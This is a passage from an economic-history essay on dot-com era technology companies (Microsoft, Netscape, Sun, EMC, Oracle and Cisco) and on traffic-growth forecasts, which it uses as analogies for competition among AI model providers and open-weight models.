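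To charge a toll on online transactions, Microsoft needed to control something that every transaction had to pass through and that no one else could supply. The browser didn't meet that condition, because publishers wrote web pages in HTML, a public format that any browser could display. A shop such as Amazon ran its software on its own computers and sent finished pages to the customer, so it needed no licence from Microsoft. If Microsoft had charged for access to Amazon, customers could have installed another browser for free. Microsoft encouraged publishers to use technologies such as ActiveX, which worked best or only in Internet Explorer, but an online shop that relied on them would have turned away customers with other browsers.

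Both Time and Slivka had noticed the difficulty in 1995. Time's profile noted that the internet had no central operating system for anyone to license. Slivka described the web as "a platform that no one controls" and thought that the important programs would run on servers, with the browser as "just enabling technology". But he gave a low priority to "server farms", companies that would rent out computing power and storage, because he expected low margins. In 2019 he added a note admitting that this was a mistake. Amazon's business of this kind had just earned $2.2 billion in one quarter, about half of the company's operating profit, on revenue of $7.6 billion.

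Internet companies were willing to pay Microsoft for space on the Windows desktop. Its executives estimated that the most prominent websites would each pay up to $10 million a year for a place on a bar of links there, and PointCast signed a contract at that price in December 1996. Microsoft mostly gave the places away to companies that agreed to promote its browser and not Netscape's. Gates had explained in 1996 that Microsoft could use the desktop to compete in browsers, sell the space to the highest bidder or promote its own services. He chose to compete in browsers, knowing that this would weaken MSN, Microsoft's online service. The space may also have been worth less than expected, since only 2.1% of new internet users between mid-1996 and mid-1998 signed up through the list of access providers that Microsoft had built into Windows.

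The public gained a good deal from the competition between Microsoft and Netscape. In its reply to the findings, Microsoft quoted Jackson's acknowledgement that Internet Explorer had given Netscape a reason to improve its browser. People could also get a browser for free, where Netscape had charged for one.

Evans's remark that winning the browser market turned out not to matter is fair if it refers to new profits, but Microsoft was mainly defending its existing ones. The U.S. Department of Justice argued that Microsoft only had to stop any rival's browser from becoming popular enough to serve as a platform, which did not require monopolising browsers. The web designer Jeffrey Zeldman (2015), in *20 Years Ago Today*, estimates that owning the browser held back the web's threat to Windows for about fifteen years. That probably overstates Microsoft's role, since the web could not yet do most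 of what Windows did. Jackson himself found too little evidence that Navigator and Java would already have brought real competition to Windows by 1999.

Browsers did become lucrative later, by sending people to a service that made money. In 2022 Google paid Apple about $20 billion to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. Microsoft held a stronger position in browsers around 2002, but its search engine was not good enough for the company to take advantage of that position.

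### Whether the antitrust case restrained Microsoft

Antitrust may also explain why Microsoft never collected the toll. Petri argues that a decade of antitrust battles weakened the company and let Google and Apple rise. If so, the forecast of Microsoft's dominance was sound, and only the law kept it from coming true.

The government sued Microsoft in May 1998, and Judge Jackson ordered the company's breakup in 2000. The following year an appeals court overturned the breakup and removed him from the case for talking to reporters about it, but it let his findings of fact stand and agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. The final settlement required Microsoft to let computer makers feature rival software and to share some technical information, but not to remove the browser from Windows. FindLaw's *U.S. and Microsoft, A Fight to the Finish?* recounts that the appeals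 court had also rejected an early injunction against combining the two.

The case did change Microsoft's behavior. In April 1998, with the lawsuit imminent, Microsoft dropped its limits on how many rival browsers most access providers could distribute, though it kept its restrictions on AOL. By then the providers had rebuilt their software around Internet Explorer and had little reason to switch back. Later, when Google was growing and Microsoft had over 90% of the browser market, Microsoft's managers had good legal reasons not to interfere with Google on Windows. Gates said in 2019 that the case had distracted him and that Microsoft would otherwise have won the market for phone software, though he was not a neutral judge.

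But the timing makes the law an unconvincing explanation for why Microsoft's toll failed. MSN had been on every Windows 95 desktop since August 1995, almost three years before the lawsuit, and it stayed far smaller than AOL. Amazon, eBay and Yahoo also built their businesses in those years without paying Microsoft for access to customers. Microsoft most directly tried to charge a toll in 2001 with HailStorm, a paid service that would store people's identities, payment details and calendars for other companies' websites to use. No court blocked HailStorm, but Microsoft couldn't find enough partners and shelved it a year later. Other companies didn't want Microsoft standing between them and their customers, and they could refuse because the web worked without HailStorm.

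### OpenAI as the next Netscape

In December 2024 John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, likened investing in OpenAI to buying Netscape in 1995 as a bet on the future of the web. Willison (2024) quotes his prediction that generative AI would become "a commodity technology layer". In another part of the post, which DeLong quotes, Gruber called ChatGPT by far the best chatbot to use, but he saw no technical advantage that would stop others from matching it.

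When Evans compared chatbots with browsers in February 2026, he counted about half a dozen organisations with models of roughly equal ability. Gemini and Meta AI were quickly gaining users through Google's and Meta's existing products. He named tabs and the merged search and address bar as the last successful new features in browsers. Microsoft's browser won even though the company's own staff saw little to set it apart. In a 1998 internal review, they wrote that the fourth version was "fundamentally not compelling" and that customers saw it as a commodity.

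Netscape's sales peaked at a little over half a billion dollars a year, while OpenAI takes in tens of billions. Netscape raised about $140 million in its IPO, and OpenAI has announced commitments of $1.4 trillion for computing. But OpenAI's competitors are also far richer than Microsoft was in 1995. The four largest cloud companies spent about $400 billion on infrastructure in 2025 and planned to spend at least $650 billion in 2026. They can pay for much of this from their existing businesses, whereas OpenAI has to keep raising money or rely on its partners to finance infrastructure. OpenAI's position relative to its rivals is therefore closer to Netscape's than one would expect from its revenue.

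Giving the product away also costs much more now. An extra copy of Internet Explorer cost Microsoft almost nothing, but every chatbot answer uses computing power. A competitor that undercuts OpenAI with a free chatbot must pay for that computing power as long as people use the chatbot. OpenAI bears the same cost for the roughly 95% of its users who don't pay, which is one reason it has turned to advertising.

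OpenAI has more products than Netscape had. It sells its models to other companies and, by Evans's account, has also tried two app platforms, a browser, a social video app, a hardware project and medical research. He thinks OpenAI is doing much of this to find something that would keep customers from leaving. Besides its browser, Netscape had server software and a popular portal. These were much of what AOL paid for when it bought the company, but they did not protect the browser.

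OpenAI also depends on other companies to reach users. Ben-Zur argues in *Why OpenAI could become the next Netscape* that OpenAI's brand, heavy use and ties to Microsoft give it more protection than Netscape had, but that Microsoft is both its supplier and its competitor. Google controls Android and the Chrome browser, through which many people reach ChatGPT. But Google has less freedom than Microsoft had in 1996, because in September 2025 an American court barred it from signing exclusive contracts to distribute Gemini. Google therefore can't impose the terms Microsoft imposed on AOL, though it can still promote Gemini in its own products.

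If the comparison with browsers holds fully, Google or Meta could take the chatbot market from OpenAI while other companies earn most of the money, as happened when Microsoft took the browser market from Netscape. But a browser only displayed services that ran on other companies' computers. A chatbot often does the work itself, on its owner's computers, and the user may never visit another company's site. Its owner could therefore keep some of the profit that went to Amazon and Google on the web, if competing chatbots do not force prices down.

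## Sun Microsystems and the standard equipment of a dot-com company

Sun's Java language had helped make Netscape's browser a threat to Windows, but Sun earned most of its money from servers, the computers that store websites and send pages to visitors. An investor who could not tell which websites would succeed could buy shares in Sun instead, for the same reason that Morgan Stanley had preferred network equipment in 1996. According to eWeek's *Editors Note* (2001), the industry's rule of thumb by 2000 was that anyone selling a web system would build it from Sun's servers, Oracle's database software, Cisco's network equipment and storage made by EMC. EMC made large cabinets of disks, and Oracle's software kept records such as orders and customer accounts.

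In September 2000 BusinessWeek called these companies the "four horsemen" of the new economy. Techdirt's *Four Horsemen Of The New Economy* (2000) summarised the magazine's argument that every new internet company had to buy from all four, so their results showed how the whole sector was doing. Techdirt's writer had seen plenty of new internet companies that used no Sun machines. A reader replied the same day that ordinary PCs running FreeBSD, a free operating system, could replace Sun's servers, and that PostgreSQL, a free database, could replace Oracle's. The reader thought only Cisco was hard to do without.

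Each of the four stocks had risen about elevenfold in five years. *The market is very unforgiving about any kind of a miss* (Rifkin, 2000) reproduces a CBS MarketWatch article from October 2000, when Sun's shares cost about 100 times its earnings and EMC's 132 times. Alan Skrainka, a strategist at the brokerage Edward Jones, calculated that EMC would have to increase its revenue by 55% to 60% a year for five years to justify its price. At that rate, its revenue would grow roughly nine- or tenfold. He also said that someone who had bought every stock priced at 100 times earnings or more over the previous 28 years, and held each for five years, would have earned 2% a year.

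### Why websites bought Sun's servers

Most early internet software ran on Unix, a family of operating systems popular in universities and research laboratories. Sun's version, Solaris, was among the best. In 1995 Sun's main competitors were building servers for the next version of Windows. Sun's chief executive, Scott McNealy, refused to follow them and spent more on Solaris, according to DQ India's *Sun A CEO's Last Stand*, a reprint of a 2004 BusinessWeek article. When the boom came, the competitors could not match Sun's servers for speed, reliability and security.

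Sun's range of servers also suited companies that did not know how many visitors to expect. A company could start its website on a small Sun server and move it to a bigger one without rewriting its programs. The largest, the E10000, held up to 64 processors and could cost more than $1 million. Venture capitalists were paying for the equipment, and most start-ups cared more about launching quickly than about its price.

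Sun advertised itself as "the dot in .com". Salon's *The Dot-cominator* (2000) described one poster that showed the E10000 looming like the Terminator. InternetNews' *Sun Drops Lowe Lintas* (2000) reported that in September 2000 Sun took its $100 million advertising account away from the agency that had created the campaign, because the agency had also made advertisements for Dell that mocked it. Dell sold much cheaper servers with Intel chips.

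In March 2000 Sun was one of the five largest companies on the Nasdaq (Bukszpan, 2015, *Here are 5 companies that first drove the Nasdaq above 5,000*). At the year's peak of $64 a share, it was worth more than $200 billion, about twelve times its yearly sales. McNealy ridiculed such prices two years later, pointing out that even at ten times sales, shareholders would get their money back in ten years only if Sun paid them all its revenue and spent nothing on parts, staff, taxes or research.

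### The computer that was meant to replace the PC

Sun and Oracle also predicted a shift away from the PC. In September 1995 Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, called the PC "a ridiculous device", in remarks archived by Elon University. He thought people would prefer a terminal costing $400 to $500 that fetched its programs and files from a network. By March 1997 he expected these "network computers" to outsell PCs nine to one by 2000, according to CMP Media's *Oracle CEO Ellison* (1997). Both companies stood to gain from the shift, since the files would sit on servers like Sun's, in databases like Oracle's.

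Sun launched its version, the JavaStation, in October 1996. *Introducing JavaStation* (Sun Microsystems, 1996) promised companies "zero administration" because technicians would maintain the software centrally instead of at every desk. The basic model cost $742, according to *Sun Offering a Lower-Cost Network Computer* (Lohr, 1996). In January 1997 McNealy acknowledged that Windows and Intel had won the PC market and presented the JavaStation as Sun's answer, but Sun did not expect to deploy large numbers until 1998 (Tech Insider, 1997). Sun stopped selling it in March 2000, according to the Linux Documentation Project.

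*Inside the Web PC* (Halfhill, 1996) presented both the enthusiasts' case for network computers and the sceptics' view that they were impractical, underpowered throwbacks to the terminals of earlier decades. Network computers soon lost their price advantage. PC makers were selling complete computers for under $1,000 in 1997 and for around $500 by 1999, and these ran all the existing Windows programs, with or without a network connection. At home, fetching software over a dial-up modem was painfully slow.

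Ellison's forecast looks better today. Much office software and storage has moved to servers. Google's Chromebook, a cheap laptop introduced in 2011, does most of its work through a browser and is close to what Ellison described. Windows did lose its dominance, though mainly to phones and tablets. Fortune (2013) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that Microsoft's share of operating systems on all computing devices fell from 97% in 2000 to 20% in 2012. Ellison was wrong about the date and the device, but Sun's shareholders suffered more from a different assumption, that Sun would supply the servers.

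### How cheap machines replaced expensive ones

Intel sold processors for most of the world's PCs, so it could spread its design costs over far more chips than Sun could with its own processors, called SPARC. Linux, a free operating system modelled on Unix, removed another of Sun's advantages. It ran on Intel-compatible computers, and programmers could usually move Unix software to it without starting again.

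Meeker and DePuy warned in 1996 that Intel machines might squeeze Sun's margins, and some of Sun's staff gave a similar warning in 1997. According to DQ India's reprint, the executive Gene Banman argued at a planning session that year that buying Intel's chips would cost Sun 30% less than making equally powerful ones itself. McNealy ended the discussion after 20 minutes by saying "I don't see the problem here". By 2004 Intel's processors were twice as fast as Sun's.

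Sun tried to enter the cheap end of the market. In September 2000 it agreed to pay $2 billion for Cobalt Networks, which sold Linux servers with Intel-compatible chips for $1,500 and kept 51% of the price after the cost of making them. Sun's overall margin was almost the same, at 52%, but a Cobalt server earned only about $765. At Sun's margin, a $100,000 server earned as much as 68 Cobalt servers. The heads of Sun's older server businesses opposed Cobalt, and Sun repeatedly cut the unit's budget. Sun Microsystems' *Form 10-K* (2002), its annual report to regulators, still described the company's aim as offering the best value "rather than offering the customer the cheapest server". Sun launched its first general-purpose server with Intel-compatible chips in August 2002.

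Sun sought reliability by building machines that seldom failed, while Google used software to keep its search engine running when machines did fail. *Web Search for a Planet* (Barroso, Dean and Hölzle, 2003) describes how Google ran the search engine on more than 15,000 machines resembling ordinary desktop PCs. Engineers divided the search index into pieces and put copies of each piece on several machines. When a user typed a query, software sent it to one machine for each piece and combined the answers. If a machine failed, the software sent queries to other machines with the same piece while somebody repaired or replaced the failed one.

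At this scale, machines fail routinely. If each of 15,000 machines broke down once every three years on average, about 14 would fail every day. But Google needed many copies anyway to handle the number of queries, so protection against failures cost little extra. It could then buy whichever parts gave the most computing for the money. Barroso and colleagues illustrated the saving with prices from late 2002.

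| | Rack of 88 small servers | One large server |
|---|---:|---:|
| Price | $278,000 | $758,000 |
| Processors (2 GHz) | 176 | 8 |
| Memory | 176 GB | 64 GB |
| Disk space | 7 TB | 8 TB |
| Price per processor | about $1,580 | about $94,750 |

The large server in this comparison also used Intel-compatible processors, so the sixtyfold difference is the premium for putting the processors in one dependable machine with fast connections between them, rather than a difference between Intel and Sun. Search was also unusually well suited to clusters of PCs, because queries mostly read the index and rarely change it. When a bank moves money between two accounts, every copy of the records has to agree, which is much harder to arrange across thousands of unreliable PCs. Barroso and colleagues accepted that large machines could still be worth their price where the parts of a calculation must constantly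 exchange data, or where software licences and administration cost far more than hardware.

Google also had to write the software that made this work, which few companies could have done in 2000, but others could still save money by replacing Unix servers with Linux ones. Amazon reported that its technology costs in the third quarter of 2001 were $17 million, or about 25%, lower than a year earlier. IT World Canada's *LINUXWORLD* gives cheaper hardware as the most notable saving, though part of the reduction came from falling telecommunications prices. Intel, which had an obvious interest in the subject, said it had saved $200 million by making the same change. CIOL's *Intel, Amazon.com credit Linux for huge savings* added that no Linux company had ever made money from Linux. Most of the gain went to the users, as in the third row of the invented law-office example, where competition cut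 prices at two layers.

### The crash and the sale of Sun

Demand fell before most customers had switched to cheap machines. In July 2000 Sun's finance chief said that demand kept exceeding the company's forecasts. Quarterly sales had risen 42% to $5 billion and new orders 54%, according to CNN Money's *Sun beats the Street* (2000). In early December McNealy told BusinessWeek that "we're sort of recession-proof", in an article reprinted in DQ India's *The Lords of Tech What Were They Thinking?*. On 18 January 2001 Sun Microsystems' *Sun's Net Income Grew 56 Percent On Revenue Growth Of 44 Percent* (2001) reported that quarterly revenue had risen 44%, but growth in orders had slowed to 32%, and orders for the quarter were smaller than revenue.

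In February Sun warned investors of lower sales. It had also dropped its dot-com slogan, and IT World Canada's *Sun seeks comic relief during network slump* reports that Sun's president, Ed Zander, proposed replacing it with "anybody want to buy a server?"

Failed internet companies were meanwhile selling their equipment. By March, eWeek counted Sun, EMC and Cisco among the biggest names in the used equipment market. A year-old Sun server did the same work as a new one, so Sun was competing with machines it had sold during the boom. The table, from Sun Microsystems' *Form 10-K* (2003), gives the company's results for each financial year to June. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of the products and services sold.

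| Year to June | Revenue, $ billion | Gross margin | Net profit or loss, $ billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1999 | 11.8 | 52% | 1.0 |
| 2000 | 15.7 | 52% | 1.9 |
| 2001 | 18.3 | 45% | 0.9 |
| 2002 | 12.5 | 39% | −0.6 |
| 2003 | 11.4 | 43% | −3.4 |

Most of the loss in 2003 came from accounting charges, including about $1.6 billion for Cobalt. Revenue fell 37% from its peak, while the shares fell 96%, to $2.34 in late 2002. Even if revenue had stayed at its 2001 level and investors had valued Sun at twice its yearly sales, a share would have been worth only about $11. Anyone who bought at $64 had therefore paid far too much, whatever happened to the business.

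But the business did deteriorate, and the crash alone cannot explain it. eWeek expected "a couple of ugly quarters" and then a recovery. Later that year Fixmer (2001), in *Look Who Gets It*, wrote that the internet was still growing quickly and that "the problem with Sun is Sun". Demand for servers recovered, but by 2004 Sun had lost a third of its market share and its sales were still falling. Its revenue never returned to its 2001 level.

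Sun did well against makers of similar machines. SPARC International's *SUN Ships Two Out of Three UNIX®/RISC Systems In US* (2002) reported that Sun had increased its share of Unix servers with specialised processors in 2001 and led that category by a wide margin. Someone who predicted in 1997 that Sun would beat other Unix server makers could have been right for years while customers were leaving the category.

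Sun's revenue began to shrink again in 2008, and it considered an offer from IBM, according to InformationWeek's *Sun's Scott McNealy Recalls Triumphs, Near Misses*. Oracle bought the company instead, completing the deal in January 2010. *Scott McNealy Can Still Dish* (Copeland, 2010) puts the price at over $7 billion, or about $5.6 billion net of Sun's cash and debt. That was around 3% of Sun's peak value. Facebook, which ran its website on cheap Linux servers, moved into Sun's old campus in 2011.

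### EMC and Oracle

*Internet technology leaders* (Healey, 2003) noted that by February 2003 all four horsemen had faded, while the older IBM and Microsoft were managing better. EMC's revenue fell from $8.9 billion in 2000 to $5.4 billion in 2002, and its shares dropped from over $100 to under $4. EMC faced the same used-equipment problem as Sun, while IBM was trying to win back the storage market.

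EMC recovered better than Sun, partly because it bought VMware, a software company, for about $635 million in a deal announced in 2003. VMware's programs let one server do the work of several, which made them useful to companies with many cheap servers. Dell, which sold inexpensive Intel servers, agreed to buy EMC in 2015 for about $67 billion, but EMC's shareholders received only around $30 a share when the deal closed, less than a third of the price in 2000.

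Oracle's business held up best. Its revenue slipped from $10.1 billion in the year to May 2000 to $9.5 billion three years later, but it stayed profitable, and by 2010 its revenue had reached $26.8 billion. In 2001, eWeek judged Oracle the best placed of the four because 56% of its revenue came from services. Much of this service revenue came from support for databases that customers already used, and they kept paying for it because leaving Oracle was difficult.

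A database is harder to replace than a server, because a company's programs contain thousands of instructions written for its particular database, and a mistake in moving the records could lose orders or payments. Amazon moved most of its servers to Linux in about a year, around 2001, but its retail business did not switch off its last Oracle database until 2019, after replacing nearly 7,500 of them. Oracle had adapted its database to Linux in the late 1990s, so a customer could replace a Sun server with a cheap one and keep the software. Cheap servers were a complement to Oracle's database, making it more attractive by reducing the cost of the whole system.

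Oracle is only a partial exception, since readers who bought its shares on Fortune's advice in 2000 still had a loss at the end of 2009. Many new web companies chose free databases and never became Oracle customers. Fortune's *Apple the lone horseman of technology* (2010) described Oracle as large and meaningful but no longer among the companies that set the direction of technology.

### Open-weight AI models

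An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. A company that pays OpenAI or Anthropic for every use of a model can save money by switching to one, much as Sun's customers could by switching to Linux and Intel chips. The company still has to pay for computing power, but several hosting firms can compete to run the same model, and none of them has to recover the cost of training it.

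The best open-weight models are close behind the paid ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) calculates the gap from the benchmark scores of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap varies by task. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity.

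Some American companies have already decided that this is good enough. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) covered a 20 November report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The chairs said that American start-ups and large companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. Their examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Like Amazon in 2001, these companies have capable engineers and a good reason to cut their computing bills. Three examples don't show how much spending has moved, however. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. If models are that hard to replace once a company has built products around them, that also protects the paid providers, as it protected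 Oracle.

Sun kept improving its products, and raised its research spending from $1.3 billion in 1999 to $2.0 billion in 2001. It declined anyway, because many websites had no use for the improvements and because Intel's chips eventually became faster as well as cheaper. This weakens the common objection that "good enough and cheaper" cannot win while the best AI model keeps improving. However, only Sun's first problem, customers who didn't need the improvements, has a clear counterpart in AI so far. Open-weight models have followed the frontier closely without overtaking it, so a customer who needs the best model still has to pay for it.

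The number of customers who need the best model depends on the work. Sorting customer emails or extracting dates from contracts does not get harder each year, so once an open-weight model does it reliably, a better model adds little. But in software development or scientific research, a better model can handle problems that earlier models could not, and buyers may keep moving to the newest one. A provider can then do well even though the price of each older level of ability collapses, if it earns enough before its competitors catch up.

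Suppose a new model costs $4 billion to train and then earns $1 billion a month above its running costs, until an open-weight model matches it and the profit disappears. The provider loses $1 billion if its lead lasts three months and gains $2 billion if it lasts six. The example exaggerates the effect, because real customers do not all leave on the same day, but a few months' difference in the lead can determine whether training a model is profitable.

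Small differences in quality also matter more in long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its attempts, while one that is right 98% of the time finishes only 13%. But a customer could give the weaker model three attempts and, if the mistakes were independent, get at least one success about 35% of the time. Google similarly used several unreliable machines in place of a reliable one. Retrying works if someone can easily tell which attempt succeeded, for example by running tests on a program. It works less well for legal advice, where a wrong answer can look as convincing as a right one, or when the model makes the same mistake every time.

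The supply of open-weight models is less secure than that of Linux was. Many companies and volunteers shared the work on Linux, whereas one developer usually pays for the expensive training run that a leading model needs. That developer can keep its next model private. Companies could still use the models they had already downloaded, but those would fall further behind. Governments may also restrict which models companies use. The Record reported that the House chairs recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. If the gaps that Raschka calculated persist, buyers under such a ban would wait about six months instead of three for an open-weight model to match each advance, which would give paid providers twice as long to profit from them.

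## Cisco and the companies that built the network

The Techdirt reader who argued in 2000 that websites could do without Sun and Oracle rightly made an exception for Cisco. A company could replace its servers with cheap PCs, but it still needed routers to connect them. Cisco sold about 80% of the routers for companies' own networks. Its share of the large, fast routers at the centre of the internet was lower, at about 70%, because a start-up called Juniper had taken much of the rest. By the early 2020s Cisco's share of all router sales had fallen to about a third, but its business had become much larger.

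| Year to July | Revenue, $ billion | Net profit or loss, $ billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2000 | 18.9 | 2.7 |
| 2001 | 22.3 | −1.0 |
| 2002 | 18.9 | 1.9 |
| 2003 | 18.9 | 3.6 |
| 2010 | 40.0 | 7.8 |
| 2025 | 56.7 | 10.2 |

Cisco still led its industry 25 years after March 2000, with three times the revenue and nearly four times the profit. But an investor who predicted this correctly and bought the shares in March 2000 did not get their money back until December 2025.

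### The write-off and the long recovery

Cisco's loss in 2001 came from overestimating demand. Parts were scarce in 2000 and customers had to wait for equipment, so some ordered the same equipment from several suppliers and planned to cancel the surplus. Cisco took these orders as real and committed to buying parts months ahead. Then internet start-ups and young telephone companies ran out of money at about the same time. Cisco's revenue fell by 30% in one quarter, from $6.7 billion to $4.7 billion, and in the quarter to April 2001 it wrote off about $2.2 billion of parts and products it no longer expected to sell. Cisco had the same advantage as the tie makers in Morgan Stanley's railroad comparison, which was that it could sell to every carrier, but this didn't help once all the carriers stopped buying.

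Investors had expected Cisco's sales to grow about 35% a year, but they shrank in both of the next two financial years (Sherwood News). Its market value fell from a peak of $579 billion in March 2000 (Bukszpan) to about $60 billion by October 2002 (Fortune, 2026).

Cisco's shares closed at $80.25 on 10 December 2025, just above their record of $80.06 from 27 March 2000 (CNBC, *Cisco's stock closes at record for first time since dot-com peak*, 2025). *Cisco Shares Finally Top Dot-Com Record After More Than 25 Years* (Vlastelica and Reinicke, 2025) attributes the recovery largely to spending on AI.

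American consumer prices rose by about 90% in those years, so a share would have had to reach roughly $150 to keep its buying power. The record of $119.36 that Fortune reported in May 2026 was still well short of that, although Cisco has also paid dividends since 2011. Cisco had also bought back more than 40% of its shares, so the company was worth only a little over $300 billion when the share price recovered.

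### The growth that the peak price required

Cisco had earned about $3 billion in the year before the peak, so buyers were paying roughly 190 times its yearly profit. The table shows how much Cisco would have had to earn ten years later to give its shareholders various returns, assuming investors would then pay 25 times yearly profit, a generous price for a large, mature company. For a return of 10% a year, for example, its value had to grow from $579 billion to $1,502 billion, which would have required a yearly profit of $60 billion.

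| Shareholders' yearly return | Cisco's value in 2010, $ billion | Profit needed, $ billion | Growth in profit per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 579 | 23 | 22% |
| 10% | 1,502 | 60 | 35% |
| 15% | 2,342 | 94 | 41% |
| What happened: −11% | about 150 | 7.8 | 10% |

The largest yearly profit that any American company had made by 2010 was ExxonMobil's $45 billion in 2008. Cisco would have had to beat that by a third to give its shareholders an ordinary return. Merely to keep its price, it needed $23 billion, more than twice what it earned in 2025. (The example treats the number of shares as fixed. Buybacks make the task somewhat easier, but they also use up cash.)

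Cisco's profit grew by 10% a year over a decade that began with a crash and included a financial crisis, a good record for a large company. Growth like that would have nearly justified the share price in 1996, which was 25 times expected earnings. The 1996 forecast about the company was still good in 2000, but by then the shares cost more relative to earnings.

### Siegel's warning

Jeremy Siegel, a finance professor at the Wharton School, did a similar calculation thirteen days before Cisco's peak. His Wall Street Journal article *Big-Cap Tech Stocks* (2000) covered nine technology companies that were each worth more than $85 billion and traded at more than 100 times their 1999 earnings. Siegel wrote that no large company had ever gone on to justify a price near 100 times earnings.

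Siegel accepted analysts' forecast that the nine companies' profits would grow more than twice as fast as those of the S&P 500 for five years, and he assumed that they would keep doing so for another five. He also assumed that investors wanted a return of 15% a year for holding such volatile shares. After ten years of this unusually fast growth, the nine would still trade at more than 40 times their earnings on average, about twice the ratio he projected for the S&P 500.

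The last column of the table gives the approximate change in each share price over the ten years after the article. The figure for AOL Time Warner includes the businesses the company later split off.

| Company | Price over 1999 earnings | Expected profit growth per year | Share price by March 2010 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Oracle | 153 | 25% | −30% |
| Qualcomm | 167 | 37% | −40% |
| Cisco | 148 | 30% | −60% |
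| EMC | 115 | 31% | −70% |
| AOL Time Warner | 217 | 32% | −75% |
| Yahoo | 623 | 56% | −80% |
| Sun | 119 | 21% | −95% |
| JDS Uniphase | 668 | 44% | −99% |
| Nortel | 106 | 21% | −100% |

An equal investment in all nine lost roughly 70%, while the S&P 500 about broke even with dividends included. All four horsemen are in the table, and so are Oracle and Nortel, which Fortune recommended five months after Siegel's article.

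Siegel called these companies superior enterprises and thought the excitement about the technology "fully justified", but he objected that "value comes from the ability to sell above cost, not from sales", and that high margins attract competitors. In September he told students that shares outside technology were not overvalued (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2000). According to Knowledge at Wharton, 420 of the companies in the S&P 500 had risen by 12 March 2001, a year after Siegel's article, and most of the losses had come from the other 80.

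Siegel's timing was partly luck. Technology shares had looked expensive by historical standards for years, and an investor who sold Cisco for that reason at the end of 1998 missed a more than threefold rise. A calculation like Siegel's can show that a price is justified only if something very unlikely happens, but not when other investors will notice.

### How fast the traffic grew

Cisco's largest customers included the carriers, which owned the long-distance network and based their plans on a statistic about traffic growth. Smith (2025), in *Everyone's wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop*, traces much of the construction to WorldCom's claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. WorldCom owned UUNET, one of the largest internet networks, so people assumed it knew. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the American telecommunications regulator, wrote in a book published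 in 2000 that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. James Crowe, who ran the carrier Level 3, told financial analysts late in 2000 that such growth proved fibre would stay scarce for years.

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, checked the claim against the measurements he could find. The middle column below gives estimates of traffic on the main American networks from *Bytes and bits* (Odlyzko, 2002). The last column starts from the same 1996 figure and doubles it every 100 days, which multiplies traffic by about 12.5 each year.

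| December | Estimated traffic, terabytes per month | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 470 million |

Traffic roughly doubled every year, faster than in any other communications service. Over five years it grew by a factor of between 27 and 47, while the popular claim implied a factor of more than 300,000.

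The claim had been true between the end of 1994 and the end of 1996, when traffic grew about ninetyfold as the public discovered the web, but people kept repeating it after growth had slowed. Odlyzko (2010) explained on a mailing list for network engineers that, for most of the period, UUNET's executives were talking about the capacity of their own network, and listeners also mistakenly applied the figure to all internet traffic.

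Anyone could have seen from simple arithmetic that internet traffic was not doubling every three months. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that if it had done so from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each user would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock, even assuming a generous 500 million users. Most people had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

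Better figures were also in print. Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman published their first estimate in October 1998, before much of the fibre was in the ground, and several consulting firms reached similar ones. The evidence was imperfect because most carriers kept their traffic figures secret, and RHK, a telecommunications consultancy, put growth at 200% a year, twice Odlyzko's estimate. But nobody produced measurements that supported the popular claim for any year after 1996. As with the threats to Netscape and Sun, most people did not act on the available information. The carriers also had a reason not to check the claim closely, since it helped them raise money.

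### What happened to the carriers and their suppliers

The carriers correctly predicted that people would want to move enormous amounts of data, but they misjudged how fast that demand would grow and misjudged even more badly who would profit from it.

According to Smith, carriers laid more than 80 million miles of fibre across the United States, and four years after the crash 85% to 95% of the fibre laid in the 1990s was still unused. That figure overstates the waste because it counts single strands of glass. Most of the cost of a cable is in digging the trench, so a sensible carrier lays far more strands than it needs at first. But several carriers had dug trenches along the same routes. Equipment makers had also learned to send dozens of colours of light through one strand, each carrying its own stream of data, and to send more data in each colour, which raised the capacity of a strand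 about fiftyfold between 1996 and 2000. Carriers could therefore serve several years of growth by replacing the equipment at the ends of strands they already used.

Odlyzko's figures for SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, show the result on a small scale. From 1996 to early 2001, its traffic from the United States grew by 88% a year and the capacity of the link by 165%. Traffic grew about twentyfold and capacity about a hundredfold, so the share of the link in use fell by four fifths. The spare capacity gave Swiss researchers faster service, but the industry had borrowed to build such links and needed to fill them.

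The carriers' borrowing turned a surplus of cable into a collapse. Once a cable is in place, sending more data through it costs very little. A carrier with interest to pay and an empty cable will accept almost any price above that cost, and a rival on the same route then has to match it. When a carrier goes bankrupt, new owners take over its cable for a fraction of what it cost to build, without most of the debt, and can make a profit at prices that would ruin the carriers still paying for theirs.

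Global Crossing, founded in 1997 to lay undersea cables, was worth nearly $50 billion at its peak and filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. A Singaporean investment company bought 61.5% of the reorganised business for $250 million. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002. Bukszpan stresses that WorldCom caused its own downfall, since it had used false accounts to overstate its assets by about $11 billion. But its business was already getting worse as prices fell, which the false accounts hid.

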